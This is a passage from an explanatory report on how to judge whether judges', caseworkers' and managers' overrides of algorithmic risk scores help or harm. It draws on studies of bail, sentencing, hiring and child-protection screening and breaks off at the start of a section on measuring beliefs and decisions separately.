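Virginia introduced a separate tool in July 2001 for people convicted of rape or sexual assault. It predicts rearrest for a sex offence or another crime against a person within five years. The tool raises the upper end of the guidelines range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, depending on which of three cutoffs the score exceeds. It never lowers the range, so it seemed the tool could only make sentences longer.

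The 2019 draft estimates that people just above the lowest cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, and that their sentences were about 34 percent longer. Yet after the tool was introduced, people convicted of rape became about 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, a later paper by Stevenson and Doleac, found the same fall for rape but a sharp increase in sentences for sexual assault.

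The draft's preferred explanation for the fall is political cover. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt more comfortable being lenient when they could point to a low score as a second opinion. Judges could hardly have learned from the score that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, because it only ranked offenders against one another and gave no probability of reoffending.

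A full-compliance simulation would not have predicted this result. Full compliance would also have been hard to define, because the tool widened the range of acceptable sentences without specifying one. A judge would have complied with the guidelines whether they used none of the added range or all of it.

### What the simulations leave out

Simulations of full compliance usually assume that the same cases would reach the judge. In Virginia, the tool applied only to certain convictions, so a prosecutor who opposed diversion might have avoided it by pressing for burglary instead of larceny. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence of this in the number or mix of eligible cases. But judges were following fewer than half of the recommendations for diversion at the time. If diversion had been automatic, prosecutors would have had a much stronger reason to change the charge.

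They would also have had other ways to avoid it. Nearly 90 percent of felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and both sides could see the risk score while they negotiated. Only about 70 percent of defendants who appeared eligible had a score. Commission staff said the form was more likely to be missing when the prosecutor had agreed to a fixed sentence. The simulation leaves those sentences unchanged, although compulsory compliance might have led to more missing forms.

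Courts may also lack places to send the extra people. According to the 2018 report, some judges may want to divert more offenders but feel that their area has too few alternatives to incarceration. A simulation can count thousands of people as diverted even if there are no treatment places for them.

The estimated gains also depend on which outcomes the simulation measures. If it measures only crime and incarceration, it counts leniency to a 19-year-old as a prediction error, even if the judge knew the risk and accepted it. Stevenson and Doleac argue in the draft that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated both how many mistakes judges make and how much an algorithm would help. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say that researchers need to specify the decision-maker's goals. The 24 percent estimate is most informative for a court whose only aims are to prevent crime and limit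 the jail population.

Imputed outcomes are least reliable for people whom judges almost never release, because there are few similar releases to estimate from. The draft checks Virginia's tool on people close to the line where the guidelines switch from recommending jail to recommending prison. Among them, the risk of new felony charges was about 13 percentage points higher for the third with the highest scores than for the third with the lowest. The score therefore had some predictive value even for people who were likely to be locked up. But the check covers only people near that line, not those whom nearly every judge imprisons.

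## Judging whether overrides help or harm

A simulation of full compliance removes the useful overrides along with the harmful ones. To keep the useful ones, an evaluator has to work out why people made them, and override logs rarely contain that information.

Suppose a tool puts a man's chance of misconduct at 15 percent and recommends release, but three judges would each set bail that he can't pay. The first has read that he threatened a witness. The second distrusts him because he has no telephone number, which barely predicts misconduct. The third accepts the 15 percent estimate but releases only people below 10 percent. All three overrides would look the same in the log. The first judge is using better information, which should improve decisions, while the second judge's reaction to the missing telephone number makes them worse. The third judge has a lower tolerance for risk. Using the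 10 percent limit prevents some offences but jails more people who would not have committed misconduct if released, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a policy question.

The man's later behaviour can't show whether the override helped or harmed, because he is in jail (the selective labels problem). Comparing misconduct rates among the defendants each judge releases can't show this either. A strict judge who releases only the 60 safest-looking defendants out of 100 will probably have a lower rate than a colleague who releases 90, even if the colleague is better at recognising risk.

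### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, remove differences in tolerance by comparing each judge with a version of the tool that has the same release rate. If a judge releases 75 percent of defendants, the tool releases the 75 percent with the lowest scores, whatever cutoff the court uses. Both release the same number of people, so they can differ only in whom they release.

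effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the people the tool would have released at the same rate

A positive number means the judge did worse than the tool. A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order gets a zero, even if they overrode the tool dozens of times.

The tool would release some people whom the judge detained, so the last rate in the formula includes outcomes that nobody observed. Angelova and colleagues estimate these outcomes from other judges' cases. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges take shifts in a bail court that runs day and night. Among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges is close to random.

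If one judge had released everyone whose score falls below a certain cutoff, that judge's cases would show how often such people offend, and the rate would apply to the other judges' cases too. If no judge has released them all, the evaluator can estimate the rate by extending the trend across judges to the point where everyone below the cutoff is released.

| Judge | Share released, among people below the cutoff | Misconduct among those released |
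|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12% |
| B | 90% | 13% |
| C | 95% | 13.5% |
| *Trend extended to full release* | 100% | 14% |

Misconduct rises by 0.1 points for each extra percentage point released, so the estimate for releasing everyone below the cutoff is 14 percent. If another judge releases the same share of all defendants as this cutoff would, and 16 percent of those released offend, that judge has done 2 points worse than the tool.

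Angelova and colleagues repeat the estimate for cutoffs that would release from just under 70 percent of defendants to all of them. They join the results with straight lines so that every judge has a matching point. Finally, they correct for chance, because a judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck.

The method relies mainly on near-random assignment. Without it, an evaluator could only assume the best or the worst about every detained person, and the share of judges who do worse than the tool could then be anything from 0 to 98 percent. The method also works when judges disagree about who is dangerous. The earlier calculation with a strict and a lenient judge assumed that the lenient one would release everyone the strict one released. This method assumes only that the average trend across judges continues up to a release rate of 100 percent.

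### Results for 62 judges

The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed hearings and one for new arrests. The tool recommended detention only for people with the top score for new arrests, about 16 percent of cases.

Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. Out of every 1,000 defendants, they detained about 100 who were recommended for release and released about 85 who were recommended for detention. Overrides therefore changed the decision for about 185 defendants but increased the number detained by only about 15.

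At equal release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool, with a standard error of 0.5. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The comparison with random release is the least certain of these results. Its standard error is 14 points, and it depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would offend if the court released everyone. Among the 83 percent whom judges did release, the rate was 15.9 percent. If both figures are right, only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have offended, which means the judges detained safer people than they released. But if the true figure for all defendants were 16.7 percent, two standard errors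 above the estimate, the rate for detained defendants would be about 21 percent, and the judges would have shown some skill in choosing whom to detain.

The comparison with the tool is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

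Differences between judges also persisted. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a result 1 point worse than the tool's, the judge's later results were about 0.7 points worse on average. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10 percent. And because all the judges saw the score, the results don't show how they would have done without it.

### What set the best judges apart

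Angelova and colleagues call a judge "low-skill" if the judge has at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the tool. They call everyone else "high-skill", so that label includes some judges whose performance is uncertain. On average, misconduct rates were 1.5 percentage points lower than the tool's for high-skill judges and 3.5 percentage points higher for low-skill judges.

High-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as other judges, and in the same score ranges. The two groups also used the information behind the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill. No other background characteristic, including experience, sex, race and politics, made a clear difference.

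- Low-skill judges were harsher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predict little. They were more lenient than high-skill judges towards people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which do predict misconduct.
- At the same score, low-skill judges set money bail about 10 points more often, although the risk report told them nothing about what a defendant could afford. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or set drug and alcohol conditions.
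- After a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony, low-skill judges cut their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no detectable change.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

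If treatment required as a condition of release keeps defendants out of trouble, part of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from that treatment rather than from better decisions about whom to release. Supervision is a less likely explanation. APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024* describes studies from five jurisdictions in which intensive supervision was no better than lighter supervision at getting people to court or preventing new arrests.

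### When misconduct is the only legitimate aim

The equal-rate comparison measures a judge's performance only by how much misconduct occurs. That suits this city, where bail judges are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct. Suppose a judge there frees a riskier defendant because she has children at home. The judge has done worse by the legal standard, but may have predicted the risk accurately. In that case, the measured loss results from the judge pursuing another aim rather than misjudging the risk.

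Angelova and colleagues looked for signs of such aims. To allow for judges who care more about violent crime than missed hearings, for example, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. Within groups defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, the share was at least 74 percent. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among people equally likely to offend, which is evidence against the idea that judges accepted more misconduct for the sake of racial fairness. These checks make hidden aims a less likely explanation, though they can't exclude an aim that affects every group alike.

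Angelova and colleagues say such results are hard to interpret in settings such as sentencing and college admissions, where decision-makers are allowed to pursue several aims. The comparison would therefore be misleading for Virginia's sentencing judges.

### Judges who follow advice to release

A study from RAND, an American policy institute, let release rates vary instead of holding them fixed. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) examined the Pittsburgh Municipal Court from 2017 to 2019, where cases were also assigned to judges at random. Fifteen percent of the judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time.

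The judges who followed the algorithm's advice most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Yet defendants assigned to the judges who followed it most were no more likely to reoffend. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the advice more often.

The reoffending rate covers everyone assigned to a judge, including the people the judge detained, so the comparison doesn't require estimating missing outcomes. But it measures the effect of being assigned a judge who often agrees with the tool, not the effect of the judge following it. A lenient judge who ignored the tool would also match most of its recommendations to release.

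The two studies complement each other because Angelova and colleagues examine whether judges release the right people, given how many they release, while Anwar and colleagues examine what happens when judges release more. If strict judges were good at picking out dangerous defendants, lenient judges would release a riskier group. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 percent to over 95 percent, but misconduct among released people was no higher under the lenient judges.

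However, poor selection can't fully explain the Pittsburgh result. If 16 percent of released people offend whatever the release rate, a judge who releases 75 of 100 defendants will release 12 who offend, and a judge who releases 95 will release about 15. Lenient judges should therefore still have had more offences among the people assigned to them. One possible explanation is that jail postpones some offences or makes later ones more likely. APPR reports that research on pretrial detention finds lasting harm to the people detained, which would be consistent with this.

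#### Counting the same fact twice

Anwar and colleagues found that judges who deviated often penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did. Criminal history is usually in the score already, so a judge who sets bail because of an old conviction, despite a low score, may be counting the conviction twice.

The pattern also appears in New York City, whose tool predicts whether people will return to court. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 88 percent of defendants. Judges followed that recommendation in 83 percent of misdemeanour cases but only 30 percent of violent felony cases. They followed it less often for people who had earlier warrants or convictions, or no stable address, even though the score already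 accounted for these factors.

In violent felony cases with this recommendation, judges released 26 percent of Black defendants and 43 percent of white defendants without conditions. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, housing and other factors, the 17-point gap shrank to 9 points. Double counting may therefore explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

Giving extra weight to a known fact isn't always a mistake, since a simple points system may give it too little. Only outcomes can show which weight is better. Goh and colleagues also couldn't tell whether judges had considered the tool's advice, so some apparent overrides may be decisions made without it.

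### Overrides when the score was wrong

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test overrides without knowing any outcomes. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that officials would later place a child outside the home or that someone would report the child again. The database wrongly returned zeros for some of the inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have shown.

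Workers were less likely to follow the advice when the displayed score was wrong. When the score was too low, they generally avoided dropping cases that needed investigation. They did slightly worse when the tool flagged a case as high-risk, which meant they needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. In those cases, they showed some tendency to go along with a mistaken score.

A different tolerance for risk can't explain this, because someone who knew only the displayed score would treat a correct 8 and a mistaken 8 alike, however cautious they were. The workers must have used other information available to them, such as the call or the family's records. But the study compares their decisions with the tool's own corrected score, so it shows only that workers could compensate for a fault in the tool. It doesn't show that they could improve on a tool that was working properly. Most of the errors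 were also small.

A 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also discusses, examined sentencing recommendations in Maryland, some of which were incorrect because of human error. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh. An evaluator who tested only one direction of error would have misjudged how well the judges caught mistakes.

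### Merchants and hiring managers

The car parts merchants described earlier lost money overall by overriding their tool. Their overrides made money on products with growing sales but lost more on mature and declining products, according to Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). A firm that looked only at the average would have stopped merchants from overriding the tool even on the growing products, where their overrides were profitable.

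Hiring lends itself to the equal-rate comparison because going against a test changes who gets the jobs but not how many vacancies a manager has to fill. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to call-centre work or data entry. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could hire whom they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one.

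The firms' main difficulty was keeping workers, half of whom left within 99 days. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that introducing the test raised the average time new workers stayed by about 15 percent. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar test scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, those hires would have been expected to stay longer.

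Hoffman and colleagues checked output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that these managers were choosing people who would work faster even if they left earlier. A harder problem is that the data didn't include job offers. If a green applicant turned down a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire counts as an exception even though the manager didn't choose to make one. Green applicants may also have been unusually weak at certain times, in ways the test didn't capture.

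Frequent overrides were associated with worse results among these hiring managers, but not among the bail judges, where the override rate didn't distinguish high-skill judges from the rest.

### A test on an organisation's own data

An organisation can run a simple version of the equal-rate comparison if it has one main, measurable aim and cases reach staff more or less at random. Suppose that a judge has decided 400 cases and released 320 people. The evaluator ranks the same 400 people by score and treats the 320 with the lowest scores as the tool's choices. (The invented figures below assume that no scores tie at the cutoff.)

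| Who would release them | People | Offended |
|---|---|---|
| Both the judge and the tool | 290 | 36 |
| Only the judge | 30 | 9 |
| Only the tool | 30 | Unknown |
| Neither | 50 | Unknown |

The judge has in effect swapped 30 people for 30 others. The swap reduced misconduct only if more than 9 of the people the judge detained against the tool's recommendation would have offended if released.

Colleagues' cases can be used to estimate how many offences would have occurred if the judge had followed the tool. Suppose that some colleagues released nearly everyone with scores in the tool's release range, and that 12.5 percent of those people offended. At that rate, the tool's 320 releases would lead to 40 offences. The 290 people whom both the judge and the tool would release account for 36 of these, which leaves about 4 among the 30 whom only the tool would release. The judge's choices led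 to 45 offences, so the overrides added about 5.

That raises the misconduct rate from 12.5 to 14.1 percent, but the margin of error on the judge's rate alone is almost 4 percentage points either way. The evaluator should therefore combine results from many judges, and check that a pattern recurs in later cases before drawing conclusions about any one judge.

1. Compare the scores, charges and ages of the people assigned to each judge on similar shifts. If one judge receives harder cases, the comparison will blame the judge for them.
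2. Repeat the calculation for each kind of outcome and each major type of case. Overrides may help in one type and do harm in another, as they did for the merchants.
3. Among people with the same score, see which facts make an override more likely. If the score already includes them, the judge may be counting them twice.
4. Look for past faults in the data, recalculate the affected scores and see whether staff overrode the wrong ones more often than the right ones.

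If assignment isn't random, or no colleague is lenient enough to provide an estimate, the evaluator can still report the break-even figure. In this example, the overrides reduced misconduct only if more than 30 percent of the 30 people in question would have offended. The rate was 12 percent among people whom both the judge and the tool would release, so the judge would have had to identify a group more than two and a half times as risky.

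## When the score measures the wrong thing

The equal-rate comparison suited bail judges whose only lawful concern was the misconduct the tool predicted. When the predicted outcome is a poor proxy for the decision's actual goal, the same method can count good overrides as mistakes.

Suppose a child-protection tool flags 100 families for investigation because it predicts that someone will report them again within a year. But the agency cares about whether a child is in danger.

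- In 60 families, someone makes a new report and a child is in danger.
- In 20 families, someone makes a new report but the children are safe. A neighbour with a grudge may be making the calls.
- In 20 families, nobody makes a new report and the children are safe.

Investigating all 100 is the right decision 80 times by the proxy and 60 times by the target. Overrides change the two counts in different ways. (The figures assume that investigating a family doesn't affect whether anyone reports it again.)

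| Flags that staff override | Right by the proxy | Right by the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 |
| The 20 with a new report but no danger | 60 | 80 |
| The 20 with neither | 100 | 80 |
| Both of these groups | 80 | 100 |
| 20 with a new report and a child in danger | 60 | 40 |

If staff recognise the 20 families with a hostile neighbour and leave them alone, the proxy result falls from 80 to 60 and the target result rises from 60 to 80. An evaluator who has only the agency's records would conclude that the overrides caused 20 mistakes. Staff who ignored 20 children in danger would also get a proxy result of 60. Staff who got every case right would get a proxy result of 80, the same as staff who investigated every family the tool flagged.

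Allegheny County's first screening tool predicted both new reports and removals to foster care. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a review by the county's human services department, later versions predict only removals, because a high score for new reports could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a firmer sign of danger, but officials and courts decide when to remove a child, so the tool still partly predicts their decisions.

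The hospital algorithm that used patients' costs in place of their health needs has the same weakness. A patient who can't get time off work to see a doctor may cost the hospital little, however ill she is. If her doctor enrols her in extra care despite a low score, an evaluator who checks the decision against her later costs may count it as an error. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, cite Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 study of this algorithm among studies in which experts partly corrected an algorithm's bias. Because the correction was only partial, a hospital can't rely on its doctors' overrides to make up for predicting the wrong outcome.

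### Aims that the score leaves out

A good override can also look like a mistake when it serves an aim that the score leaves out, such as Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants. In child protection, some of the omitted aims are legal duties.

Screening tools of this kind mostly summarise a family's past contact with the authorities and don't use the new allegation. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, point out that the predictions therefore don't fully match the legal standard for screening a report. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and a low score. They should not investigate an allegation that, even if true, would not count as abuse or neglect under state law, even if the child has a high score.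 Going against the score is correct in both cases, whatever happens to the child later.

The score, a predicted chance of foster care, also leaves out effects that are more open to judgement. An investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family, and it takes staff time that another child may need. A worker who decides not to investigate a borderline family may be giving weight to these effects.

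### Risk and the benefit of acting

Even a perfect prediction of harm would not show where an investigation does the most good. Suppose a child in family A has a 40 percent chance of coming to harm, and a caseworker already visits every week. Another investigation would lower the chance to 38 percent. A child in family B has a 15 percent chance, which an investigation would lower to 5 percent. A risk score would rank A well above B, but investigating 100 families like A would protect 2 children, while investigating 100 families like B would protect 10.

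gain from acting = expected harm if nobody acts − expected harm if someone acts − cost of acting

At best, a risk score estimates only the first term. The second depends on what the agency can do for the family, and the third includes omitted payoffs such as the burden of an investigation. If workers choose B over A, a comparison based on risk will count two errors, one for each family.

The agency already knows many of the high-risk families. In the year before the new report, it had investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score in Grimon and Mills's data. Another visit may have added little for some of them.

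### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills tested a risk score in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers review new reports and agree on which families to investigate, about 30 percent of the total. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Grimon and Mills randomised which households' scores the teams could see, and kept each household in the same group if someone reported it again.

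The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether officials will place the child in foster care within two years. The predicted chance is below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The tool made no recommendation, and workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score. They didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

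Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 percent lower when teams had access to the score, at about 13 per 100 children instead of about 17. Chance could explain this difference, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 43 percent to an increase of about 2 percent.

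The main outcome is an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and all six components fell. Chance alone would produce a difference in the index this large about one time in twenty (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index dropped from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, although Grimon and Mills had not planned that test.

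Grimon and Mills had registered the index's six components before the trial, but not how to combine them. Four other ways of combining them gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.10. An error by the organisation running the tool also overwrote some of the random assignments. Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children for this reason, and 80 of those remaining moved from the control group to the group with the score. Under their most cautious assumption about those 80, the fall in the index shrinks to 0.04 and the p-value rises to 0.10. The trial is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the score reduced harm.

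Another check supports this. For 11 percent of the children in the group with the score, workers tried to look up the score but found it temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as the control group.

#### What the workers changed

Access to the score did not raise the number of investigations, either overall or for children with high scores. With or without the score, teams investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones. An evaluator who treated a high score as advice to investigate would have measured compliance of about zero.

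But the teams did investigate different children. Among families they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when they had the score, which suggests that they had become better at recognising low-risk cases. Among the children they did investigate, the share with a discovered injury rose from 6 to 11 percent. The score seems to have led workers to investigate some children and leave others with similar scores alone, so the monotonicity assumption from earlier sections fits this trial badly.

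The meeting notes suggest how this happened. When workers had the score, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention family structure, such as siblings and custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Nearly all the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think that a quick summary of the family's history freed workers to concentrate on the new allegation and what had changed. They also suggest that workers considered how much an investigation would help, as well as how high the risk was. The results fit that explanation, but the trial did not test it directly.

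The agency's own records showed almost none of this. Neither new reports nor removals to foster care changed significantly. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals, but was more likely to detect one in new reports. Reports from the police, which investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5 percent and reports from schools rose by 7.6 percent, though chance could explain both changes. Grimon and Mills conclude that new reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare because they depend on who happens to be watching the family.

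### Would the score alone have done better?

Colorado law did not allow the score to decide which families to investigate, so Grimon and Mills simulated a group in which it did. They ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed the agency would investigate the top 30 percent, the same share workers chose. They estimated harm for four groups of children.

| | The score rule would investigate | The score rule would not investigate |
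|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Actual harm | Actual harm, assuming the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| Workers did not investigate | Actual harm minus an assumed benefit | Actual harm |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the rule, because it means that no child suffers when the rule cancels the workers' investigations. For the bottom left cell, Grimon and Mills tried a range of possible benefits. Workers with the score had slightly better results than the rule at any benefit below one standard deviation, and about the same results at larger benefits. One standard deviation would be a very large effect for a single investigation, as it is about twice the difference in harm between children who enter foster care and those who don't.

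However, the difference between the workers and the rule was not statistically significant at any realistic level of benefit. The paper's abstract says that workers and the algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation in efficiency and equity", but on harm to children the evidence shows only that the rule did not beat the workers, even under assumptions that favour the rule.

The simulation also assumes that an investigation would help every child equally, except those with no recorded harm to prevent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers did well by choosing the families who would benefit most. The rule also uses a score that leaves out the new allegation and was not designed to be the sole basis for decisions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool that took the allegation into account would do.

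Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should require an investigation at the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 and whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above average when workers had the score. So a mandatory rule might have helped before the tool arrived, but showing workers the score seems to have achieved much of the same benefit. This evidence comes from a small group of children, and the drop in harm has a p-value of 0.07.

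The estimates of whom the rule would investigate are firmer, because they don't require guesses about unseen harm. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers did. In the simulation, the extra investigations did not reduce harm to these groups by more than workers did with the score.

### A trial in which high scores led to action

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found a different pattern in a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial tested the effect of adding a risk score to the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment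 fell, and there was no sign that racial disparities widened.

Only the Northampton tool changed behaviour as measured by agreement with the score, yet both trials found signs of benefit to children. Agreement probably differed because the staff were making different decisions. The Colorado teams were assessing a new allegation, which the law required them to consider but the score did not include. Predicted risk may be a better guide to where more help would be useful when a supervisor is choosing which cases need closer scrutiny.

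The evidence of benefit in Northampton relies on later hotline reports, which Allegheny County stopped predicting and Grimon and Mills consider noisy. Moving a child to foster care also changes who sees the child and who might call the hotline. Fewer reports could mean less maltreatment, less observation or both. Hospital records like those in Colorado would help show which.

### Which scores caseworkers use

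A summary figure for either trial can hide that staff respond to some scores and ignore others. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 screening meetings held in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The meetings covered 207 reports, and only some teams could see the score.

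Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they usually said the tool gave too much weight to history or particular risk factors, or lacked context. They did not object to the tool in principle. Even so, Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score led a team to change its decision.

Staff have good reason to pay more attention to extreme scores. In Douglas County, a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, compared with 35 percent for a child with a score of 20. But if staff ignore the middle scores, making the tool more accurate in that range won't change their decisions.

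In another western county, a technical limit meant that only teams meeting in the morning could see the score. Haim and Vaithianathan compared morning and afternoon decisions in about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. They found that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports but had no effect on higher-risk ones. The effects were small and faded over time, so measuring them only in the first few months would have overestimated the tool's lasting influence.

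The Douglas County caseworkers were right that their tool emphasised history and lacked context. But a caseworker could raise the same objection to any score they disagreed with, including one that correctly identified a child in danger. The transcripts record the reason a team gave for an override, which is not enough to show that the override was sound.

### When a wider aim becomes an excuse

If every override can count as serving some aim that the score leaves out, no evidence could show that an override was wrong. A worker who, out of prejudice, investigates Black families more readily than white families with the same score could defend those decisions by saying that the score misses things.

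In the Colorado control group, workers were 19 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children with the same score. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. If the extra investigations had been protecting children from dangers that the score missed, harm should have risen when those investigations stopped. Grimon and Mills detected no such rise, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so it could have missed a moderate increase.

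Allegheny County provides a larger sample, since more than half of its reports involve a Black child. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared decisions before and after the county introduced its tool in 2016. Before then, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The researchers later calculated scores for these earlier reports and found that the gap was still 6 points among reports with the same score. Introducing the tool reduced the overall gap in investigations by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months by about half. The effects came mainly from high-risk reports, for which the tool recommends an investigation by default.

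Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that needless investigations and missed cases became less common for both Black and white children. However, they identified these errors from later removals, which are the outcome the tool predicts. This measure would count a decision to ignore a high score as good if the child stayed safely at home, but it would also count a decision to investigate as correct if officials then removed a child who would have been safe at home. The fall in errors is therefore weaker evidence about children's safety than the Colorado hospital records, although the change in the racial gap doesn't depend on this measure.

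Requiring staff to follow the score would not have guaranteed fairness either, because in Colorado following it would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families. An evaluator needs evidence about the particular kind of override in dispute to help determine whether it serves a legitimate wider aim or reflects bias or error.

| Check | Result that supports a wider aim | Result that suggests bias or error |
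|---|---|---|
| Measure outcomes outside the score's own data, such as hospital visits | Children whom staff left alone despite high scores suffer no more harm than average | They suffer much more harm than average |
| Have staff record their reason before they know the outcome | It names a legal duty or a fact that the score lacks | It repeats something already in the score |
| Compare similar cases across groups | Staff apply the reason to every group | Staff apply it mainly to one group |
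| Estimate the effect of acting, through a trial or by comparing strict and lenient staff | Action helps most in the cases staff choose | It would help more in the cases they pass over |
| See what happens when such overrides become less common | Outcomes get worse | Outcomes stay the same or improve |

No single check is conclusive. A family might suffer little harm after an override because of good staff judgment or luck, so the first check needs many cases. Staff can also learn which reasons sound acceptable, so written reasons are more useful alongside a comparison of similar cases.

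Outside data also have gaps. Hospital records miss untreated injuries, and parents who fear an investigation may avoid hospitals. Grimon and Mills therefore checked whether access to the score had changed the total number of hospital visits. The total had barely changed, so a general reluctance to seek care probably does not explain the fall in injuries.

Some aims have no outcome to measure. Hospital records can show whether a child came to harm after workers decided not to investigate the family, but not how much extra risk is worth accepting to spare families an investigation. The agency has to decide that before anyone evaluates the overrides. The evaluator can then check whether staff apply the same standard to every family.

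## When the score changes what people aim for

A score can change what people believe about a case. It can also change how much weight they give to whatever the tool measures, so staff may apply a different standard once they have a score, even if their agency has already decided how much risk to accept.

Suppose a judge releases anyone she thinks has less than a 25 percent chance of misconduct. She puts one defendant's chance at 20 percent and would release him, but she detains him after seeing his risk score. The score may have raised her estimate to 30 percent, which is the kind of effect its designers intended. Or her estimate may still be 20 percent, but seeing a score in every file has made her more cautious. If she now releases only people below 15 percent, the court has become stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

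In a sentencing exercise with 340 judges by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), a risk assessment made judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. The judges may have changed their estimates of the two defendants' risk, or they may have started to care more about risk. Comparing decisions with and without the score can't separate these explanations, even when researchers randomise who sees the score, because either one could produce the same decision.

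### Measuring beliefs and decisions separately

Asking someone for a risk estimate as well as a decision makes them think about risk, even if they never see a score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) avoided this by asking some people for risk estimates and others for decisions.

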